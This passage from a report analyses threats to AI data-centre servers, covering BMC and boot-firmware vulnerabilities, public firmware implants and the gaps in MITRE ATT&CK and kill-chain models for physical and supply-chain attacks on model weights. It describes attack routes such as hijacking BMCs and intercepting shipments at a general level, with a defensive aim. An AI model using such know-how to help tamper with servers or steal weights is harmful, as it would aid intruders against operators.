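Modern boot firmware follows a standard called UEFI, which replaced BIOS. Each stage of the boot process is supposed to check the next before running it. For example, a UEFI feature called Secure Boot blocks any bootloader that lacks a valid signature.

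Guo and Tomlinson consider a hardware root of trust effective against attacks on boot firmware, but its effectiveness depends on how much of the firmware it checks. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes tests by the firmware security company Binarly on a Supermicro board with a root of trust for its BMC. The board checked only the BMC's bootloader at start-up, so the BMC's operating system still ran after Binarly altered its core.

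A BMC can also undermine the stages that follow it. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from AMI, which supplies many server makers. According to *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the researchers used the BMC to change how a server started and got into its main operating system without a user's password. Secure Boot was off on that server, but they also showed that the BMC could turn it off by writing directly to the chip that stores the boot firmware.

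### Why reinstalling does not remove it

Boot firmware is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the drives doesn't change it. Reinstalling doesn't change the BMC's firmware either, because that is also stored outside the drives. Some UEFI attacks instead hide in a small partition of the drive, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so replacing the drive would remove them.

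Tampered firmware can also stay on a server after a new customer takes it over. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* recounts the firmware security company's 2019 demonstration that an attacker could rent a cloud server, install malicious BMC firmware and leave it there for the next customer. The servers were "bare-metal", meaning that a customer rents the whole machine instead of sharing it. An AI developer that rents such machines could receive a compromised one even if nobody had tampered with the original shipment.

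Operators usually replace firmware by installing an update, but the suspect firmware may be what installs it. A compromised BMC could report success without installing anything. Writing a clean copy to the chip with external equipment or replacing the board is more reliable.

Cleaning a single chip may not be enough. If the defender restores the boot firmware but leaves a compromised BMC in place, the BMC may be able to write the malicious code back. The defender would have to clean every component that can rewrite another, on every server that might be affected.

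### What security software can see

Antivirus and similar tools run within the operating system on the main processors. A BMC has its own processor, memory and operating system, so those tools cannot inspect it directly. Michael Katchinskiy of Lava, a data centre security company, makes this point in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) and adds that BMCs often receive far less monitoring than the systems they manage.

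Malicious boot firmware runs on the main processors before the security software does, so it can alter the operating system that the software relies on for information. Even a tool designed to read the firmware chip may do so through code that the attacker controls.

A compromised BMC has to use a network to receive commands or send anything out, and equipment elsewhere on that network can record the traffic. Eclypsium's claim that network monitoring is "blind" to a compromised BMC therefore seems too strong. Eclypsium sells products that look for firmware threats, so it has a commercial reason to stress what other tools miss. NVIDIA advises companies to log BMC activity and watch for unexpected logins or firmware changes.

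### The extra firmware in an AI server

An AI server has everything above plus several components that an ordinary office server lacks or has only in a simpler form. Each of these additional components runs its own firmware.

| Component | Job | What tampering might offer a weight thief |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Run the model and hold its weights | The weights themselves, if the altered firmware passes the chip's own checks |
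| High-speed network cards and data processing units | Move data between servers and storage | Any unencrypted weights that pass through, and a possible way out |
| NVLink and InfiniBand switches | Connect accelerators within and between racks | Unencrypted parts of the model in transit |
| Power controllers | Regulate electricity to servers and racks | Little data, but a way to force a restart |
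| Cooling controllers | Run pumps and fans and watch for leaks | Little data, but a way to cause a shutdown |

Power and cooling controllers are better suited to sabotage than to theft, although a forced restart could help a thief who is already recording the PCIe link. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building's power and cooling systems to a separate NIST project.

Lava's research group, Lava Labs, put firmware at the top of its 2026 ranking of security risks for AI data centres. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* gives the full list:

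1. Firmware and hardware integrity compromise
2. Network and interconnect vulnerabilities
3. Unsafe separation of customers and reuse of resources
4. Insecure out-of-band management (the separate network and controllers, such as BMCs, for managing servers remotely)
5. AI infrastructure supply chain compromise
6. Insecure facility and data centre management systems
7. Insecure handling of data and other files
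8. Gaps in certification and in providers' transparency
9. Insecure operational services
10. Slow patches and gaps in vendors' advance warnings of flaws

Lava Labs says the top five risks in its ranking operate below the operating system, are hard to detect and can affect an entire cluster. Firmware attacks rank first, but the order is based mainly on severity, so they are not necessarily the most common. Lava is a security company and has an interest in persuading data centre operators that they need protection.

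The categories also overlap. A server with firmware altered in transit would fit both the first and fifth risks, and a hijacked BMC would fit the first and fourth. Slow patching comes last because Lava Labs considers it the easiest risk to detect and fix. That may understate its importance, because a slow patch can leave a firmware flaw open for months.

### The MegaRAC flaw

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software. An attacker who could reach the BMC's management interface could get full administrator access without a password, then control the server remotely and tamper with its firmware. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

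AMI's BMC technology is in millions of devices from companies including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia, but when SecurityWeek covered the flaw, Eclypsium had confirmed it only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* also lists nine products from the storage company NetApp. It gives the affected versions of MegaRAC as 12 before 12.7 and 13 before 13.5. AMI released patches, which each server maker then had to pass on to its customers.

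On 25 June 2025, CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025). Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product. According to Eclypsium, it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue.

CISA did not name the attackers or victims or say what the attackers did with their access. The listing is good evidence that someone used the flaw in real attacks, but it doesn't show that they left altered firmware behind. There is no public evidence that they targeted an AI developer.

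### Three rounds of repairs at Supermicro

The Supermicro flaws would help an attacker later in an operation, because they require administrator access to the BMC. An attacker with that access can use them to install malicious firmware and keep control of both the BMC and the server's main operating system.

Supermicro's BMCs check the signature on an update to confirm that the firmware is genuine. NVIDIA's researchers found a way to bypass this check, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly then bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro patched both problems, but Binarly bypassed those patches too. A third set of patches followed in January 2026.

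Ivanov confirms in *Have you patched?* (2026) that the latest patches block the known attacks and prevent anyone from reinstalling the older, vulnerable firmware. He is still concerned that Supermicro did not replace its firmware signing keys. He is also concerned that on one board, the new check runs inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC could potentially bypass it.

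Supermicro lists more than 100 affected products, all of which need a BMC update, and says it knows of no malicious use of the flaws. In a later advisory, it describes another BMC flaw that could let an attacker with administrator privileges permanently compromise the controller.

Administrator access can be easy to get. Lava's researchers broke into some BMCs within minutes by guessing basic passwords, according to Plumb. They also found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet still offering an old management protocol. About two-thirds of these disclosed scrambled passwords, which an attacker can try to crack offline. The security company runZero counted 86,000 exposed BMCs and found more than a dozen new flaws in several major makers' products, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

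These counts are weak evidence about frontier AI developers, because they should keep their BMCs on an isolated network. Choosing different BMC software would not remove the risk. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports critical flaws that runZero found in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to products such as MegaRAC.

### Boot-firmware implants in real attacks

In 2018 ESET reported that attackers had used a malicious boot firmware implant called LoJax. It attributed the implant to Sednit, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The group had targeted government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. LoJax affected Windows computers whose firmware chips had weak protection against rewriting, and the attackers needed administrator access to install it. Every time the computer started, the implant put malware back on the disk. ESET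 advised rewriting the firmware chip or, failing that, replacing the motherboard.

In 2022 Kaspersky described MoonBounce, malicious firmware that it linked to APT41, a group widely associated with the Chinese state. Kaspersky found it on only one machine. The attackers altered an existing part of the boot firmware, and the malicious code worked in memory without leaving files on the disk. Kaspersky assumed that they had installed it remotely but could not establish how.

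The two cases show that capable groups have used these methods outside the laboratory and could do so without intercepting a shipment, though neither involved AI model weights.

### In transit or over the network

An interceptor has the server before the developer has set a password on it, and can write directly to the firmware chip, bypassing the normal update process. An interceptor could install something like the NSA's BIOS implant. A root of trust that checks the chip at start-up may still detect the change.

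A remote attacker first needs a route to the machine, such as a stolen password or a flaw like the one in MegaRAC. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reports a flaw that could provide another route, in boot firmware code shared by virtually all major server makers. It lets an attacker run malicious code while a server starts, but only if the server is set up to boot over a network. The attacker also needs some inside knowledge and has only a few moments to act. Patches were already available for some systems when Harper wrote.

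An attacker who intercepts hardware in transit and one who breaks in remotely can leave identical code on the same chip, so examining the code may not reveal how it got there. Damaged packaging would suggest interception, while an unexplained login or firmware update would suggest a remote attack. But a careful interceptor reseals the box, and someone who controls a baseboard management controller (BMC) may be able to delete its logs.

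The most useful evidence is a trustworthy record of the firmware from the day the server arrived. If the firmware was clean then and is altered now, someone changed it after delivery, who could have been an insider or a technician rather than a remote hacker. If the developer has no such record, the change could have happened at any time from manufacture onward.

The developer's next steps depend on whether the firmware was tampered with during an interception or through a remote attack. After an interception, the developer should examine other servers from the same shipment and find out who handled them. After a remote attack, it should change passwords and check every machine on the same management network. A developer that can't tell which happened has to do both, and some of the affected servers may be running a model at the time.

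## How does MITRE ATT&amp;CK record hardware and firmware attacks?

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attacker behaviour that it describes as "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026). Many security teams use it as a checklist, asking whether they could stop or detect each behaviour listed. A team that works this way may never consider a physical attack that is missing or has only a thin entry.

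### What an entry contains

A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a network (Initial Access), staying on a machine (Persistence) or getting data out (Exfiltration). A technique is a way of achieving it. In an example from MITRE ATT&CK, an attacker dumps credentials (the technique) to achieve credential access (the tactic). Some techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques.

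Each entry can list procedure examples, which are named groups or pieces of malware that have used the technique. It also lists mitigations, which make the technique harder to use, and a detection strategy, which contains analytics (patterns of activity to look for) and the logs where they should appear. For altered boot firmware, MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for T1542.001 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) lists unexpected writes to the firmware and the Windows logs that would show them.

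The current release is version 20, which came out on 13 October 2026 and has since had a minor update, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for that month. Its main matrix, Enterprise, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own matrices. The highlights of version 20 include attacks on American water utilities and new techniques involving AI, but nothing on hardware or physical access.

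Two earlier releases affected the hardware entries more. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports that the biggest changes in version 18, released in October 2025, were to the defensive content. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) for April, version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The entry for altered boot firmware now comes under Stealth as well as Persistence.

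The counts below come from versions of the entries that MITRE had online between October 2025 and August 2026, so version 20 may have changed a few of them.

| Entry | Main tactic | Procedure examples | Mitigations | What the detection strategy looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware Additions (T1200) | Initial Access | 1 | 2 | A new device, followed by new activity |
| Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | Initial Access | 5, none involving hardware | 6 | Tampered software packages and updates |
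| Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | Initial Access | 0 | 1 | Failed start-up checks and unexpected components |
| System Firmware (T1542.001) | Persistence | 3 | 3 | Unexpected writes to boot firmware |
| Component Firmware (T1542.002) | Persistence | 2 | 1 | Unsigned updates and suspicious firmware tools |
| Bootkit (T1542.003) | Persistence | 9 | 2 | Changes to the part of a drive that starts the computer |
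| ROMMONkit (T1542.004) | Persistence | 0 | 3 | Changes to the boot firmware of Cisco equipment |
| Replication Through Removable Media (T1091) | Initial Access, Lateral Movement | 28 | 3 | Programs that run from a removable drive |
| Exfiltration over USB (T1052.001) | Exfiltration | 7 | 3 | A USB device, followed by heavy file access |

The two entries about removable media have 35 of the 55 examples, while Hardware Additions and Compromise Hardware Supply Chain together have one. The counts reflect what investigators have found and published, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers use each method.

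### Planted devices

MITRE ATT&CK's *Hardware Additions* (2018) covers accessories, network equipment and other computing devices that an attacker physically connects to a system or network. Such a device might record or alter network traffic, type commands, read a computer's memory directly or create a new wireless access point. The entry has no sub-techniques, so ATT&CK gives the same advice for a keylogger, a cheap laptop and an implant inside a server.

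MITRE calls public references to attackers using the technique "scarce", although many professional security testers use it. The only example MITRE lists is a group called DarkVishnya, which connected Raspberry Pis, inexpensive laptops and USB attack tools to reach companies' internal networks. But the keyloggers at Sumitomo Mitsui and the Raspberry Pi that UNC2891 connected to a bank's network would also fit. A security team that sets its priorities by the number of listed examples would underrate the technique.

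The first mitigation is to let only registered devices join the network, for instance by requiring a digital certificate. This could have kept UNC2891's computer off the bank's network. The second is to make computers reject unknown accessories. Neither would do much against an interposer on a server's memory slot or PCIe link, because the interposer doesn't have to join the network or identify itself as an accessory.

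The detection strategy links a new device to the activity that follows. A computer detects new hardware, and shortly afterwards the same user or session starts programs, or the computer opens a new storage volume. Other signs may include injected keystrokes, a driver that gives direct access to memory, or an unfamiliar network address. Each event can be harmless, but defenders can search for the sequence even if nobody saw the device being connected. The strategy fails if the computer never detects the device, which is a problem with the passive network taps that MITRE includes in this technique.

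MITRE has deprecated a separate entry called *Unauthorized user introduces compromise delivery mechanism* and directs readers to Hardware Additions "where appropriate". The focus of the title has shifted from a person bringing something in to the device.

The older entry belonged to PRE-ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do before and during their first intrusion. MITRE removed the whole catalogue in version 8, in October 2020, and replaced it with two new tactics in the Enterprise matrix, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2020). The new tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, cover researching a target and acquiring tools.

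In PRE-ATT&CK, MITRE rated whether common defences could detect each technique and how difficult it was for the attacker. The current entries lack these ratings, but they survive in copies kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Readers of Hardware Additions now have to look elsewhere, such as to RAND's scores, to judge whether an amateur could carry out the attack.

The Hardware Additions entry is also used for attacks that it doesn't really describe. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, matched ATT&CK with VERIS, a standard vocabulary for recording security incidents. It matched both "physical access" and "hardware tampering" in VERIS to Hardware Additions, although physical access includes someone sitting down at a keyboard, which adds no hardware.

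### Equipment altered before delivery

MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) covers the manipulation of products or their delivery before the final customer receives them. It lists nine ways this can happen, most of which involve software, such as manipulating code repositories and update systems. The last two are the sale of modified or counterfeit products to legitimate distributors and "shipment interdiction", which is listed without explanation.

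The rest of the entry would be of little help to a developer worried about interdiction. Its examples include attackers who compromised IT companies and software installers, and malware that criminals hid in pirated programs. Five of the six mitigations concern code, software updates or user accounts. The detection strategy starts when someone installs a suspicious package, which might not happen on a server with altered hardware.

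The sub-technique Compromise Hardware Supply Chain is more relevant. MITRE ATT&CK defines it as manipulating hardware components before the final customer receives the product, and counts altered firmware as part of it. It does not distinguish factory tampering from interception in transit.

The sub-technique has no procedure examples. The NSA's own account of altering equipment bound for Syria's telecoms operator seems to fit the definition closely, so the lack of examples doesn't mean that such attacks are undocumented.

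The only mitigation listed is to check the integrity of the boot process, using a secure start-up sequence and a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can record which firmware ran. This is a sensible defence against someone who rewrites the boot firmware in a warehouse, but it is much less useful against an added component that leaves the firmware unchanged, or against a manufacturer that has corrupted the root of trust.

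The detection strategy again follows a chain of events. Firmware changes version unexpectedly or fails signature checks, the components no longer match the recorded list, the server fails attestation or other start-up checks, and unknown drivers or programs then run. Detecting some of these signs requires a record of the server's earlier state. If someone altered the server before delivery, the developer's first inventory will include the alteration, so the developer also needs a reliable list of components and firmware from the manufacturer.

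Until at least April 2025, MITRE also advised defenders to physically inspect hardware for signs of tampering. That advice appears in an earlier version of the sub-technique, MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), but was gone by August 2026. MITRE probably dropped it when it rewrote the detection advice for version 18. The current strategy relies on the server's self-reported data and does not require anyone to open the case, so it might miss a purely electrical interposer that a technician could see.

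Other catalogues only partly fill this gap. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195.003 Compromise Hardware Supply Chain* adds a hardware integrity check from the CRI Profile, a set of security controls for financial companies. For phones and tablets, MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2022) recommends security updates, which may help a device detect unauthorised changes. CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of generic attack patterns, includes tampering with a computer on a loading dock, but maps it to ATT&CK's software sub-technique, probably because the attacker installs malicious software.

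### Altered firmware

Pre-OS Boot (T1542) covers attacks on whatever runs before the operating system. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists five sub-techniques under it. Four are in the table above. In the fifth, TFTP Boot, an attacker makes network equipment load a malicious system image from a server.

The System Firmware sub-technique in MITRE ATT&CK's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) covers attacks on a computer's BIOS or UEFI. Its three examples are an implant from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, LoJax, and an older piece of malware called Mebromi. MoonBounce would be an obvious fourth. The mitigations are start-up checks anchored in hardware, tight control of administrator accounts, and firmware updates.

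The System Firmware entry lists only Windows and network devices as platforms. Most AI servers run Linux, so a company that filters ATT&CK by operating system could miss the entry.

The detection strategy also depends on the attacker working through the running computer. It involves monitoring for unexpected writes to the firmware, updating tools run by the wrong accounts, and unusual restarts. An interceptor or a hijacked BMC can write directly to the firmware chip, which may leave no such record, so a defender would have to rely on the start-up checks.

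The other firmware in an AI server comes under Component Firmware, which also appears in MITRE ATT&CK's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019). MITRE notes that a server's components may have weaker firmware checks than the main system. Its examples are Cyclops Blink, malware that altered genuine firmware for devices such as WatchGuard firewalls, and the Equation Group, which could overwrite the firmware of some hard drives. MITRE doesn't name BMCs, accelerators or data processing units there, so an AI developer has to work out for itself that the entry covers them.

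Regular updates are the only mitigation, although a component that is already compromised may not really install them.

Bootkit has nine examples, more than any other firmware-related entry covered here. A bootkit changes the parts of a drive that start the operating system, but one of the examples is TrickBot, malware that MITRE ATT&CK says can implant code in a device's firmware. TrickBot might fit better under System Firmware, so the exact counts are only a rough guide. ROMMONkit, which covers only Cisco's boot firmware, has no examples.

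All these sub-techniques describe what the attacker achieved but not how they reached the chip, so analysts need a second entry to record the route. For example, they would record the NSA's BIOS implant on an intercepted computer under both Compromise Hardware Supply Chain and System Firmware.

### USB drives and other media

MITRE ATT&CK's *Replication Through Removable Media* (2017) has the longest list of examples, including Stuxnet, Agent.btz and the criminal group FIN7, which mailed infected USB drives to potential victims. Some of FIN7's devices emulated keyboards, so they count as hardware additions too. The entry also covers attackers who alter a drive's firmware or the machine that formats it, so an attack can start in the supply chain.

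The Enterprise entry explains only how Stuxnet's code copied itself from a removable drive to a computer. For industrial control systems, MITRE ATT&CK's *Replication Through Removable Media* (2020) adds that a willing insider or a third party, such as a contractor, may have brought the drive in. This detail is more useful to a developer deciding whom to search at the door.

Attackers can also use removable drives to relay commands and files between an isolated computer and one on the internet, as MITRE ATT&CK's *Communication Through Removable Media* (2017) describes. They must first compromise both computers.

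The main entry for theft is MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2017), which covers copying data to an external drive, phone or similar device that a user brings in. All seven of its examples are in its only sub-technique, *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020), which covers USB devices. The detection strategy is to look for a new USB device followed by the reading or copying of many sensitive files. This suits model weights well, because unexpected copying of terabytes of data should be easy to notice.

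But a thief can also pull out one of the server's own drives and leave with it. The thief doesn't connect a USB device or copy a file, so neither warning sign would appear.

### The entries and the chain of custody

The table below matches these entries to stages in a server's life and ways of reaching it. An empty cell means that no entry describes that step.

| Stage or route | Reaching the equipment | Altering it or connecting a device | Taking data |
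|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain | No weights present yet |
| Intercepting freight | Supply Chain Compromise, as one item in a list | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain | No weights present yet |
| Entering a building | | Hardware Additions, Replication Through Removable Media, firmware entries | Exfiltration Over Physical Medium, for copying only |
| Repair | | Hardware Additions, firmware entries | Exfiltration Over Physical Medium, for copying only |
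| Disposal | | Not needed | |
| Seizure by force | | Not needed | Exfiltration Over Physical Medium, for copying only |

ATT&CK is strongest once the attacker has done something that a computer or network can record. For example, if an attacker connects a Raspberry Pi with a mobile modem to the network, the Hardware Additions technique covers that step, and another technique covers sending data out by Wi-Fi, mobile network, Bluetooth or other radio. Between those steps, the attacker has to find credentials and reach the machine with the weights, which the Enterprise matrix covers in much more detail. A defender who misses the device therefore has several later chances to notice the theft.

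The column for reaching the equipment has only one filled cell, based on the phrase "shipment interdiction". The entries include no examples of forged badges, intruders posing as cleaners or armed robbery, partly because such acts leave few traces in computer logs.

A separate MITRE matrix for embedded systems, the specialised computers inside larger equipment, covers repair slightly better. Its *Exfiltration* page includes stealing data through debug ports, diagnostic routines and other maintenance features. A dishonest field engineer might use similar features on a server component, but a team that consults only the Enterprise matrix won't see the entry.

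ATT&CK's format could include the missing steps. SlashSec's *Techniques and Procedures Overview*, a catalogue of physical intrusion in the same style, has entries for following an employee through a door, cloning a badge, stealing a server and searching through rubbish. The overview gives no procedure examples, so it lists possible techniques without recording whether attackers have used them.

Disposal is probably the easiest gap for a developer to close. A company could review every ATT&CK entry in the table without checking who collects its failed drives or whether anyone has wiped them.

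## Why do kill-chain and ATT&amp;CK models fit physical attacks poorly?

The defence contractor Lockheed Martin devised the cyber kill chain to help protect computer networks from well-resourced spies. MITRE created ATT&CK to test how well defenders could detect intruders already inside a network. Companies now use both for much broader planning, but neither was designed for attacks such as tampering with a server during shipping.

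### The seven phases

The phrase "kill chain" comes from American military targeting, in which forces find, fix, track, target, engage and assess an enemy. A failure at any point interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, applied the idea to intruders, who in their model must complete seven phases in order:

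1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses and researches a target, for example by collecting email addresses from websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines remote-control malware with code that exploits a flaw, often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends this package to the target.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, by using a software flaw or fooling a person.
5. Installation: the malware sets up a backdoor so that the attacker can stay.
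6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the attacker, who can then operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, usually copying data.

A defender can stop an attack by blocking any one phase, and anything the attacker reuses from an earlier attempt gives the defender something to block. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin's incident team dealt with three malicious emails from the same attackers within three weeks. The third exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the team still stopped the attack, because the attackers had reused the same backdoor and an internet address from the second attempt.

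From 2004 to 2010, the team saw sophisticated attackers deliver malware mostly through email attachments, websites and USB drives. Only the last involves a physical object.

### What MITRE lets into ATT&CK

The design paper *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the knowledge base as focused on "how external adversaries compromise and operate within computer information networks". ATT&CK grew out of exercises on part of MITRE's own corporate network, in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them from the records the computers produced. The first version, in 2013, was mainly about Windows. MITRE published ATT&CK in 2015 with 96 techniques.

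According to the paper's 2020 revision, most of the content comes from public reports of real incidents. MITRE also includes published research that attackers are likely to copy. It tries to leave out theoretical techniques that defenders will probably never meet because they are too difficult or not useful enough. The evidence for a technique can fall into any of four categories:

- Reported: a public source describes its use in a real attack.
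- Reported, non-public: the technique is publicly known, but the reports of its use are private.
- Underreported: attackers probably use it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share.
- Unreported: nobody has reported an attacker using it, but published research suggests that attackers might.

MITRE uses its discretion in the last two categories, so it can include a technique without a known case. It is stricter about its examples of particular groups using a technique. These must be based on open sources, and MITRE says it does not accept leaked or classified information.

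Unlike the kill chain's phases, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an attacker may skip some of them. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the two models as complementary, with the kill chain giving the broad sequence and ATT&CK the detail.

### One server in both models

Suppose a state learns which servers an AI developer has ordered, intercepts one during shipping and adds an implant. The server passes the developer's acceptance checks and goes into a training cluster, where the implant obtains the key that decrypts the cluster's storage and sends that key out. Months later, a bribed technician leaves with an encrypted drive that holds a copy of the weights. No such theft is publicly known, but each part resembles something attackers or researchers have done.

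| Step | Kill chain | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what the developer has ordered and how it will travel | Fits Reconnaissance | Fits the Reconnaissance tactic |
| Build the implant | Squeezed into Weaponization, which describes packaging malware | Fits the Resource Development tactic |
| Get hold of the crate | No phase | Squeezed into Supply Chain Compromise, as one item in a list |
| Open the server, add the implant and reseal the crate | Wrong order: Installation before Delivery | Squeezed into Compromise Hardware Supply Chain |
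| Get the altered server through acceptance | Squeezed into Delivery | No technique |
| Wait for staff to connect the server and give it access to storage | No phase | No technique |
| Obtain the key and send it out | Fits the last two phases | Fits the Credential Access and Exfiltration tactics |
| Remove the drive | Squeezed into Actions on Objectives | No technique |

Both models handle the theft of the key well because it is the step most like an ordinary intrusion. ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do, so it can reasonably omit the moment when staff connect the server. But a developer should not overlook that moment, because it is the last chance to check the machine before trusting it with secrets.

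A more generous reading restores the order of the kill chain by treating the altered server as the weapon, its shipment by the freight company as delivery, and switching it on as the start of exploitation. This leaves nothing for the installation phase. It also gives the developer little to act on, because the defences that Hutchins and colleagues suggest for the early phases include web analytics, proxy filters and antivirus scanning.

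Removing the drive is a second operation. The attacker has to recruit the technician and get the drive past the guards, so a kill chain for this theft would start again at reconnaissance.

### Cases that MITRE does not count

The ban on leaked material may explain why MITRE ATT&CK lists no examples of compromised hardware supply chains. The NSA's account of its Syrian operation, for example, is public only because of a leak. But MITRE may not apply the ban strictly. Its examples of altered boot firmware include the Hacking Team implant, which researchers found in files that a hacker stole from the company and published in 2015.

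The evidence rule is a weaker explanation for missing techniques. Compromise Hardware Supply Chain has an entry but no examples, so a lack of known cases does not automatically keep a technique out. Strom and colleagues also describe a looser standard for Linux and Mac computers, because fewer attacks on them are reported than on Windows. For those systems, MITRE may accept evidence of real use even if nobody has tied it to a persistent group, and it could do the same for hardware.

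ATT&CK has no technique for the armed robbery of a data centre, probably because it covers operations within computer networks, and a robber who carries a server out of the building is not operating within one. Secrecy cannot explain the omission, since the Chicago case was public.

The kill chain has no formal rule about evidence, but its account of delivery came from one company's network defenders, who were unlikely to see a shipment that had been tampered with. *Tecnicas Avanzadas de Ciberseguridad* (2023), a Spanish-language survey of attack models, also points out that ATT&CK may lack highly sophisticated techniques until someone detects and documents them.

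MITRE has a good reason to be selective about adding physical attacks to ATT&CK. Version 20 already has 706 Enterprise techniques and sub-techniques, and Strom and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a company to cover every one. Adding every imaginable physical attack would make it harder for defenders to pick out the likely ones. But this is a poor argument against adding a few entries for interception, burglary and stolen equipment, all of which have happened.

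### Records from the victim's own machines

ATT&CK still reflects its origins in detection. Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK lists 703 detection strategies for Enterprise, almost one for every technique and sub-technique, but only 44 mitigations. The imbalance is smaller than these counts suggest, because one mitigation can apply to many techniques. The detection strategies for hardware attacks rely mainly on logs from the victim's computers and network, but a server that is switched off in a warehouse produces no logs.

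This also hampers an investigation. Hutchins and colleagues advise analysts who catch an attack in a late phase to work backwards through the earlier ones, because they cannot block the next delivery without knowing how the last one arrived. In the example, analysts might notice the implant sending out the key and then search for the original infection in email and web records, where they would find nothing. The useful evidence would be shipping documents and broken seals, which the carrier or the receiving staff may have.

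Dependence on computer records explains why the advice on physical attacks is thin, but not why some attacks have no entry. Missing records don't account for the gap, because MITRE's format allows for entries that say detection is impossible, and buildings produce their own records, such as badge logs and camera footage.

This explanation is particularly weak for the stolen drive. The relevant entry in MITRE ATT&CK covers only copying, but a running server normally logs the loss of one of its drives, and the developer could compare that log with its repair tickets. MITRE could therefore write a detection strategy for this theft from the kind of data it already uses.

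The best argument for continuing to use both models against physical attackers is that most of them eventually return to the network. The NSA's beacon in Syria had to contact the agency, and the implant in the example has to send the key somewhere. A developer that blocks unexpected outgoing traffic can stop the attack at that point without knowing how the implant arrived. The argument is weaker if the attacker brings a separate connection, as the criminals who planted a mobile modem in a bank did, and it doesn't apply if a technician carries a drive out in a bag.

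### Tampering before the developer owns the server

Hutchins and colleagues describe an intruder as someone who breaches a trusted boundary and then establishes a presence inside it. An attacker who intercepts hardware before delivery installs the implant first, and the developer's own staff later bring it across the boundary.

This is a serious problem for the kill chain because its phases have an order. It matters less for ATT&CK, whose definition of supply-chain compromise explicitly covers tampering before the final customer receives a product. However, ATT&CK lists this tampering under Initial Access, which blurs the distinction between tampering with a product and gaining access through it. In the example, the state alters the server during shipping but gains no access to the developer's systems until staff connect the machine, perhaps weeks later. Until then, the developer can inspect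 it without putting any weights at risk.

The timing also affects who can defend the server. Before delivery, the manufacturer, integrator and carrier control it. The developer cannot run its own monitoring software in their warehouses, but it can put security requirements in their contracts and check what arrives. Lockheed Martin and MITRE wrote mainly for the organisation under attack, so their models offer little help with defences that other companies must carry out.

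Burglary, dishonest repairs and stolen drives can all happen after the developer takes ownership, so early tampering does not explain why kill-chain and ATT&CK models fit them poorly.

### Many steps under one label

An analyst using ATT&CK would record most of the NSA's Syrian operation, from diverting the shipment to repackaging it, as one sub-technique, Compromise Hardware Supply Chain. By contrast, Strom and colleagues describe separate sub-techniques for stealing credentials from the memory of a Windows security process, from the Windows account database and from Linux password files.

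A similar problem arises with planted devices. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense links even the development of a physical device, such as a card skimmer, to Hardware Additions. This puts someone who builds a device in a workshop under the same heading as someone at an unlocked computer, although they take different risks and a guard could stop only the person at the computer.

A broad label such as "compromised hardware" makes some defences easy to miss. A developer that sees only that label may think first of start-up checks, although it could also have kept its delivery schedule secret, used trusted couriers or inspected the seals.

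MITRE chose this level of detail deliberately. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between broad models such as the kill chain and databases of individual software exploits. By 2020 some techniques had become very broad and others very narrow, so MITRE introduced sub-techniques to make the level of detail more consistent. A separate entry for every action in a warehouse would make the catalogue unwieldy again.

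But the paper also gives tests for when a behaviour deserves its own entry, such as whether attackers carry it out differently and whether it needs different detection or mitigation. The paper applies these tests to SQL injection, a common attack on website databases, and concludes that it belongs within an existing technique because its variants are similar enough to detect and prevent in the same ways.

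The case for treating interdiction separately is stronger, because using decoy addresses and comparing the delivered machine with a genuine one can work against an interceptor but not against a corrupt factory. MITRE could add interdiction as a fourth sub-technique of Supply Chain Compromise without making ATT&CK noticeably harder to use. The remaining obstacle is evidence, since the most detailed accounts of how interceptors work come from leaks.

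### Cost and the risk of arrest

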